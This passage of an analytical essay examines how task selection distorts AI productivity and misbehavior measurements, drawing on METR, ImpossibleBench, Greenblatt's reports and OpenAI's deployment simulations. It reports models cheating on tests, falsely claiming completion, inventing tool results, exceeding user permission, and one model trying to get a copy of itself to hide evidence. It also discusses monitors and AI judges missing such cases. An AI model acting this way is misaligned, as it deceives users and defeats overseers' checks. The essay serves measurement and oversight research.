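$$\text{speedup on old tasks} = \frac{\sum t\,n}{\sum t'\,n}, \qquad \text{speedup on new tasks} = \frac{\sum t\,n'}{\sum t'\,n'}.$$

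Neither formula measures how much more valuable the worker's output has become. Suppose each hour of A is worth ten points, as is the first hour's worth of B, but each additional hour's worth of B adds only 1.2. The old work was worth 90 + 10 = 100 points. The new work is worth 50 + 10 + 49 × 1.2, or about 119. The worker produces only 19% more value, even though the new tasks would take 5.5 times as long without AI.

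In a note published in May, METR (2026) argues that the gain in value should lie between the speedup on the old mix of tasks (1.1 times) and the speedup on the new mix (5.5 times). With AI, a worker who keeps the old mix can do 1.1 times as much of everything, so the gain should be at least that large. Before AI, the worker could have done the new mix at 1/5.5 of its present size in ten hours, but chose the old mix instead. The old work must therefore have been worth at least 1/5.5 as much as the new work, so the gain is at most 5.5 times.

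This reasoning assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that workers know how much AI speeds up each task and choose the most valuable mix. METR warns that the order could reverse if they don't. That warning is worth taking seriously because developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who divides eight hours equally between documents and pull requests. AI speeds up only the pull requests, and value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The table compares two versions of this example with tasks A and B.

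| Example | Speedup on old tasks | Gain in value | Speedup on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.50 times |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 1.67 times | 2.24 times | 3.00 times |
| Task B ten times as fast | 1.10 times | 1.19 times | 5.50 times |

The range is especially wide when people start doing large amounts of something they hardly did before. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app might previously have taken months, so the speedup is very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him relative to that time.

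This also affects estimates from usage data, because the data record the new tasks. In 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%, based on calculations that people used it for around 11% of O*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time needed by 80%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high because people may have shifted toward the requests within each O*NET task that Claude speeds up most. If A and B belonged to one O*NET task and people used Claude only for B, the records would show a tenfold speedup, even though the old work as a whole became only 1.1 times as fast.

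### Asking workers about speed and value

METR (2026) also tried to measure the difference by surveying 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR expected this order but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI saved no time on the rest of the week's work, the speedup would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, though the website might add little to the academic's research.

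A survey can cover work that developers would withhold from a trial, but it relies on people to judge their own productivity. METR examined seven respondents who had answered two or more questions with values of at least 10x. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with unusual views on AI may be overrepresented.

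In the survey report, METR also says that people in the first trial didn't seem to change which tasks they did because they had AI, so time saved was a more plausible measure of value there. But it adds that the tasks in both trials may have fallen somewhere between the pre-AI and post-AI mixes. The follow-up's −18% therefore couldn't be treated as the speedup on either mix, even if developers had withheld no tasks.

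### Experiments that leave less to choose

METR listed several ways to continue its research. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none would remove some of the selection between tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection between people. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

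METR is also studying records of ordinary AI use. Its *Notes* page lists a February 2026 analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff that aimed to set an upper limit on productivity gains. An upper limit makes sense for such data because people tend to use Claude Code where they expect it to save them time.

Another option is to give everyone the same task, which leaves participants nothing to withhold. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

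Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers had given for refusing to take part. But because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either one improves on working without AI. METR also chose the tasks, rather than letting participants choose them. Researchers who spend a tenth of their time on tasks like these would save less than 5% of their working week by switching to Fable 5, if the switch made no difference to their other work.

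## Misbehavior rates measured in everyday use

If a model cheats or misreports mainly when it can't finish a task properly, people who avoid such tasks will rarely see it misbehave. A low misbehavior rate in usage data may then reflect the tasks people chose more than the model. Tests and users' experience mostly support the link between difficulty and misbehavior, although instructions and training also matter a lot. Changes in the tasks people brought to ordinary ChatGPT conversations seem to have affected misbehavior rates only modestly. The effect could be much larger for agents, whose users have moved to harder tasks.

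### How avoiding hard tasks hides misbehavior

In the simplest version of the argument, a model misbehaves only when it can't do a task honestly, and then does so with probability *h*. If *p(x)* is the chance that it can do task *x* honestly, its chance of misbehaving is

$$m(x) = h \times (1 - p(x)).$$

The misbehavior rate in usage data is then *h* times the model's failure rate on the tasks users bring. In the first section's example, the model fails on 40% of all potential tasks but only 22% of those that cautious users bring. If *h* is 5%, the misbehavior rate is 2% across all potential tasks and 1.1% in the cautious users' sessions.

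A more capable model will have a lower misbehavior rate even if *h* stays the same, because it gets stuck less often. The improved model in the example of a changing task mix succeeds on 77% of potential tasks, so its misbehavior rate across all of them would be 1.15% instead of 2%. But its users also brought harder tasks, and their success rate rose by only about one point. The misbehavior rate in their sessions would therefore fall only from 1.11% to 1.05%.

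### Coding tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) came close to measuring *h* directly. They altered the automated tests for coding tasks from two benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. No honest solution could pass, so *p* was zero and every pass meant that the model had cheated.

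The LiveCodeBench benchmark contains short programming problems, while SWE-bench tasks require fixes to real software projects with many files. When the team changed a single expected result in each task's tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. The tasks were equally impossible, so impossibility can't explain the gap. The SWE-bench tasks were larger and the models had more tools for them, and either difference could have contributed.

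Letting models submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. The team suggests that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But the team counted only cheats that passed the tests, so extra attempts also gave models more chances to make a cheat work. This way of counting may also partly explain why more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench.

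GPT-5 cheated on 76% of impossible tasks, but it could still have a low cheating rate in everyday coding. If one session in a hundred contained an impossible task and GPT-5 never cheated otherwise, it would cheat in 0.76% of sessions.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed task set and, in a June post, reported more detected cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

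| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. They are more useful as evidence of where the cheating occurred. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every run of those tasks. Short tasks also have little influence on whether the curve crosses 50% at 11 hours or 270 hours.

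This fits the argument that models cheat when they can't finish a task, but long tasks may also give them more opportunities to cheat. METR adds that the task's wording and the agent's instructions can affect the cheating rate. Someone who gave GPT-5.6 Sol only short tasks might see little cheating.

### Causes other than difficulty

The wording of instructions strongly affected how often models cheated in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests when given loose instructions, but on 1% when told to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The stricter wording lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.

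On the SWE-bench version, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So *h* isn't a fixed property of a model, and two people with equally hard tasks could see very different misbehavior rates because one writes better instructions.

Some misbehavior probably has little to do with difficulty. OpenAI researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, which is behavior that earns credit in training without doing what the developers wanted. Arithmetic simple enough for a calculator can't have been hard for GPT-5.1. If a model misbehaved only in this way, people who mostly asked it to do easy arithmetic would see more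 misbehavior than people who gave it hard research problems.

### What people with hard tasks report

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and on work that a program couldn't easily check. On some sets of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

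Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he often leaves agents to run on their own for a long time. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical coding tasks to see much less misbehavior. His post is based mainly on his own experience and includes no count of sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a misbehavior rate. He thinks differences in tasks partly explain why his impression differs from that of AI company employees who consider the same models well behaved.

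His comparison of the two models shows how easily a change in tasks can look like a change in the model. He saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but around the time Opus 4.6 came out, he also began giving agents more tasks of the kind that seem to invite cheating. He thinks this may account for much of the increase. If a careful user can't separate the two causes from memory, an analyst who has only monthly totals will find it even harder.

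Users choose tasks based on both how difficult they are and how easy the results are to check. Anthropic's engineers, for example, tended to give Claude work they could check easily, which would keep misbehavior low in their sessions even if the work was difficult. Task length may also have a separate effect. Opus 4.5 often stopped early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once, and a user with short tasks would never reach that limit.

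In a reply to the post, one developer described Opus 4.6 breaking something several times a week in ordinary coding, then claiming that the test had already been failing. This suggests that misreporting isn't confined to unusually hard work. An employee of an AI company, who also replied, didn't dispute Greenblatt's particular claims but stressed that current models generally admit to mistakes when asked directly.

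Greenblatt also found that when he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. A company could make its figures more accurate by asking the model that question at the end of a random sample of sessions. The answers would reveal some false claims of success that users missed, though the method would fail with a model that had learned to deny its mistakes.

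Greenblatt also doubts that a fixed task set can show whether new models behave better. The tasks near the limit of a model's abilities change as models improve, so a set that was hard for one model may be easy for the next. He notes that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet its cheating rate on impossible tasks, which don't become easier as models improve, was about 20%, similar to earlier models.

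### Rates in ChatGPT conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures from everyday use. The OpenAI team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these conversations were with GPT-5.4 and took place over two weeks in March. The team used GPT-5 to check one response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed content. The table shows five of these that involve misleading the user.

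| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 35 |

One response can have several of these problems, so adding the rates can count it more than once. For GPT-5.4, the share of responses with at least one of the five problems must be between 0.32%, the rate of the most common problem, and 1.07%, the sum of all five rates.

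The figures are also per response, not per conversation. If each response had an independent 0.32% chance of presenting false information as true, about 3% of ten-response conversations would contain at least one case. Cases probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the true share lower.

The sample leaves out much of the work where misbehavior seems most likely. It excludes business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The rates therefore depend on what users chose to bring to ChatGPT and which of those conversations OpenAI chose to analyze.

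Williams and colleagues give rates by kind of misbehavior, not by how hard the request was, so their figures can't show whether difficulty matters in ordinary chat. Requests, or at least something besides the model, do seem to affect the rates. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models could also explain the variation between weeks.

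Real conversations have an advantage over tests because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. When asked to tell evaluations from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with all of the cheating tests, including impossible coding tasks. The cheating rate on those impossible tasks may therefore differ from the rate on impossible tasks that users bring.

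### What the judge misses

All of these rates depend on an AI judge. Zhong and colleagues gave AI judges transcripts in which the model was known to have cheated. The judges caught 86% to 89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If judges also miss a larger share of misbehavior on complex tasks in everyday use, recorded rates will understate it most on those tasks, where it is most common.

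Greenblatt had similar trouble when he used AI models to review other models' work. The reviewers often believed misleading write-ups and did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. A judge with a fixed list of known misbehaviors may detect those well but miss new kinds.

OpenAI's judge can read the model's reasoning, and some of the judge's categories depend on that reasoning. For example, the judge can decide that a model knowingly presented false information as true only if the reasoning contains some sign that the model knew. If models' reasoning became less revealing, the recorded rate could fall while the behavior stayed the same.

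GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt, and METR takes some comfort from the fact that OpenAI detected it and shared the incidents. If future models showed far less misbehavior, METR might worry more about serious misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. The reported incidents already included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

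### Coding agents inside AI companies

OpenAI also looks for misbehavior in the coding agents its own staff use. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, GPT-5.4 reviews sessions after they end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It looks for actions that seem inconsistent with the user's intent or company rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. The system has reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

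With so many interactions, even very rare behavior should appear. But dividing the number of confirmed cases by tens of millions would give a misbehavior rate that is hard to interpret. Human review removes false alarms, but it doesn't find cases that GPT-5.4 failed to flag. The denominator may also include many routine actions, such as opening a file, that offered little chance to misbehave. A rate per session, reported separately for long unsupervised jobs, would be more informative.

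Anthropic has reported a related behavior, which it calls "overeagerness", in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Its models sometimes go beyond what the user allowed in order to succeed at difficult tasks. Redwood Research links both overeagerness and overselling to an apparent drive to look successful. But Greenblatt rarely saw overeagerness in his own use, so even someone with very hard tasks may not see every kind of misbehavior that difficulty produces.

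### A higher rate from the same model

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions on easy tasks, 0.5% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones. The task counts below come from the earlier example in which cautious users respond to a better model. Here, the model stays the same and users become willing to try more.

| Class of task | Misbehavior rate | Brought before | Brought now |
|---|---|---|---|
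| Easy | 0.1% | 36 | 36 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 15 | 27 |
| Hard | 5% | 3 | 21 |
| All | | 54 | 84 |
| Observed misbehavior rate | | 0.48% | 1.45% |

The observed rate triples even though the model's behavior on each class of task is unchanged. A reporter might conclude that the model had become more dishonest. The rate across all 100 potential tasks is 1.69% throughout, so the earlier figure of 0.48% was more misleading than the later one.

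Now suppose the company releases a new model that is half as likely to misbehave on every class of task, and this improvement leads users to bring the larger set. The observed rate would be 0.73%, still about 50% higher than before. To keep the rate at 0.48%, the new model would have to misbehave only a third as often as the old one on every class.

If the judge misses some misbehavior, both the recorded rate and its increase can be too low. Suppose the judge catches 90% of misbehavior on easy and medium tasks but only half on hard ones. With the original model, the recorded rate would rise from 0.32% to 0.81%, while the true rate would rise from 0.48% to 1.45%.

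The task mix strongly affects the overall misbehavior rate because the model misbehaves 50 times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones. Before the change, hard tasks made up 6% of sessions but accounted for 57% of misbehavior. A small error in measuring the share of hard tasks can therefore cause a large error in the overall rate.

### Rerunning old conversations on a new model

OpenAI already uses a version of the test suggested earlier for success rates, in which a new model answers requests that people made to the old one. Williams and colleagues cut off each sampled conversation after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next response, and use a judge to grade it. After release, the team runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

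The method can show that a change came from the model. The rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. When the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2, the forecast rate was 198, so almost all of the increase appeared without any change in users' tasks, such as more requests that needed tools.

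Other forecasts were much less accurate. The team forecast that the rate of presenting false information as true would fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322. For calculator hacking, the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehavior rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. For disallowed content, they were right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7.

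Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as rerunning conversations, partly because many of the rates barely changed. Rerunning conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. It then improved its method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results. It later corrected errors in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with.

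### How much the old task mix matters

The rerun conversations contain the tasks people chose for the old model, so the forecast does not account for any later change in the tasks people choose.

In the invented example, the new model is half as prone to misbehave, so its forecast misbehavior rate is 0.24%, half the old rate. After release, users bring it more hard tasks, and the actual rate is 0.73%, which is about three times the forecast and higher than the old rate. The forecast is still correct as a comparison of the two models on the same tasks.

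Williams and colleagues measured this error for GPT-5.4. They ran the model on conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2, then on conversations started with GPT-5.4. The two runs differed only in the conversations used. They also compared the second run with GPT-5.4's real responses, which showed how much error came from imperfect simulation.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors. The team estimates that without it, the worst error across the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5, a little less than the factor of three in the invented example. Changes in the tasks people brought must have mattered less for a typical category.

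A test with much older conversations supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reran 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when the available models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. OpenAI had expected that people who volunteered their chats would share fewer sensitive ones, and that habits would have changed since then. Even so, using conversations two years out of date made the forecasts only moderately worse.

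These results are reassuring about chat, but the test of GPT-5.4 came too early to detect a slow change in users' habits. It covered days 7 to 21 after release. In the earlier debugging example, users had made only about 15% of their eventual change in requests after one week and 39% after three. Repeating the comparison six months after release would be a stronger test. GPT-5.4 was also a modest step from GPT-5.2, and the team warns that its results don't show how well the method would work if models' abilities expanded suddenly.

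The mix of tasks could matter much more for agents. OpenAI tested the method on about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions, using another model to imitate the tools so that the agent couldn't affect live systems. When that model had enough information about the original session, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in the simulation were close to its rates in real use.

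That comparison checks the simulation on tasks employees had already given GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories when OpenAI ran it on the same sessions, and the tasks can't explain the difference because they didn't change. But the result doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave once employees gave it larger jobs, as Anthropic's engineers did when their models improved.

The method can also miss rare behavior. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehavior is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

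The same approach would help with a changing task mix. In the invented example, a sample of 100,000 old conversations would include about 5,600 hard ones, enough to find around 140 cases of misbehavior by the new model. If OpenAI published a separate rate for each class of task, anyone could calculate the overall rate for a harder mix, which in this example is 0.73% instead of 0.24%. As with other reweighting, the result could still be wrong if the hard tasks people brought to the old model were easier than those they save for the new one.
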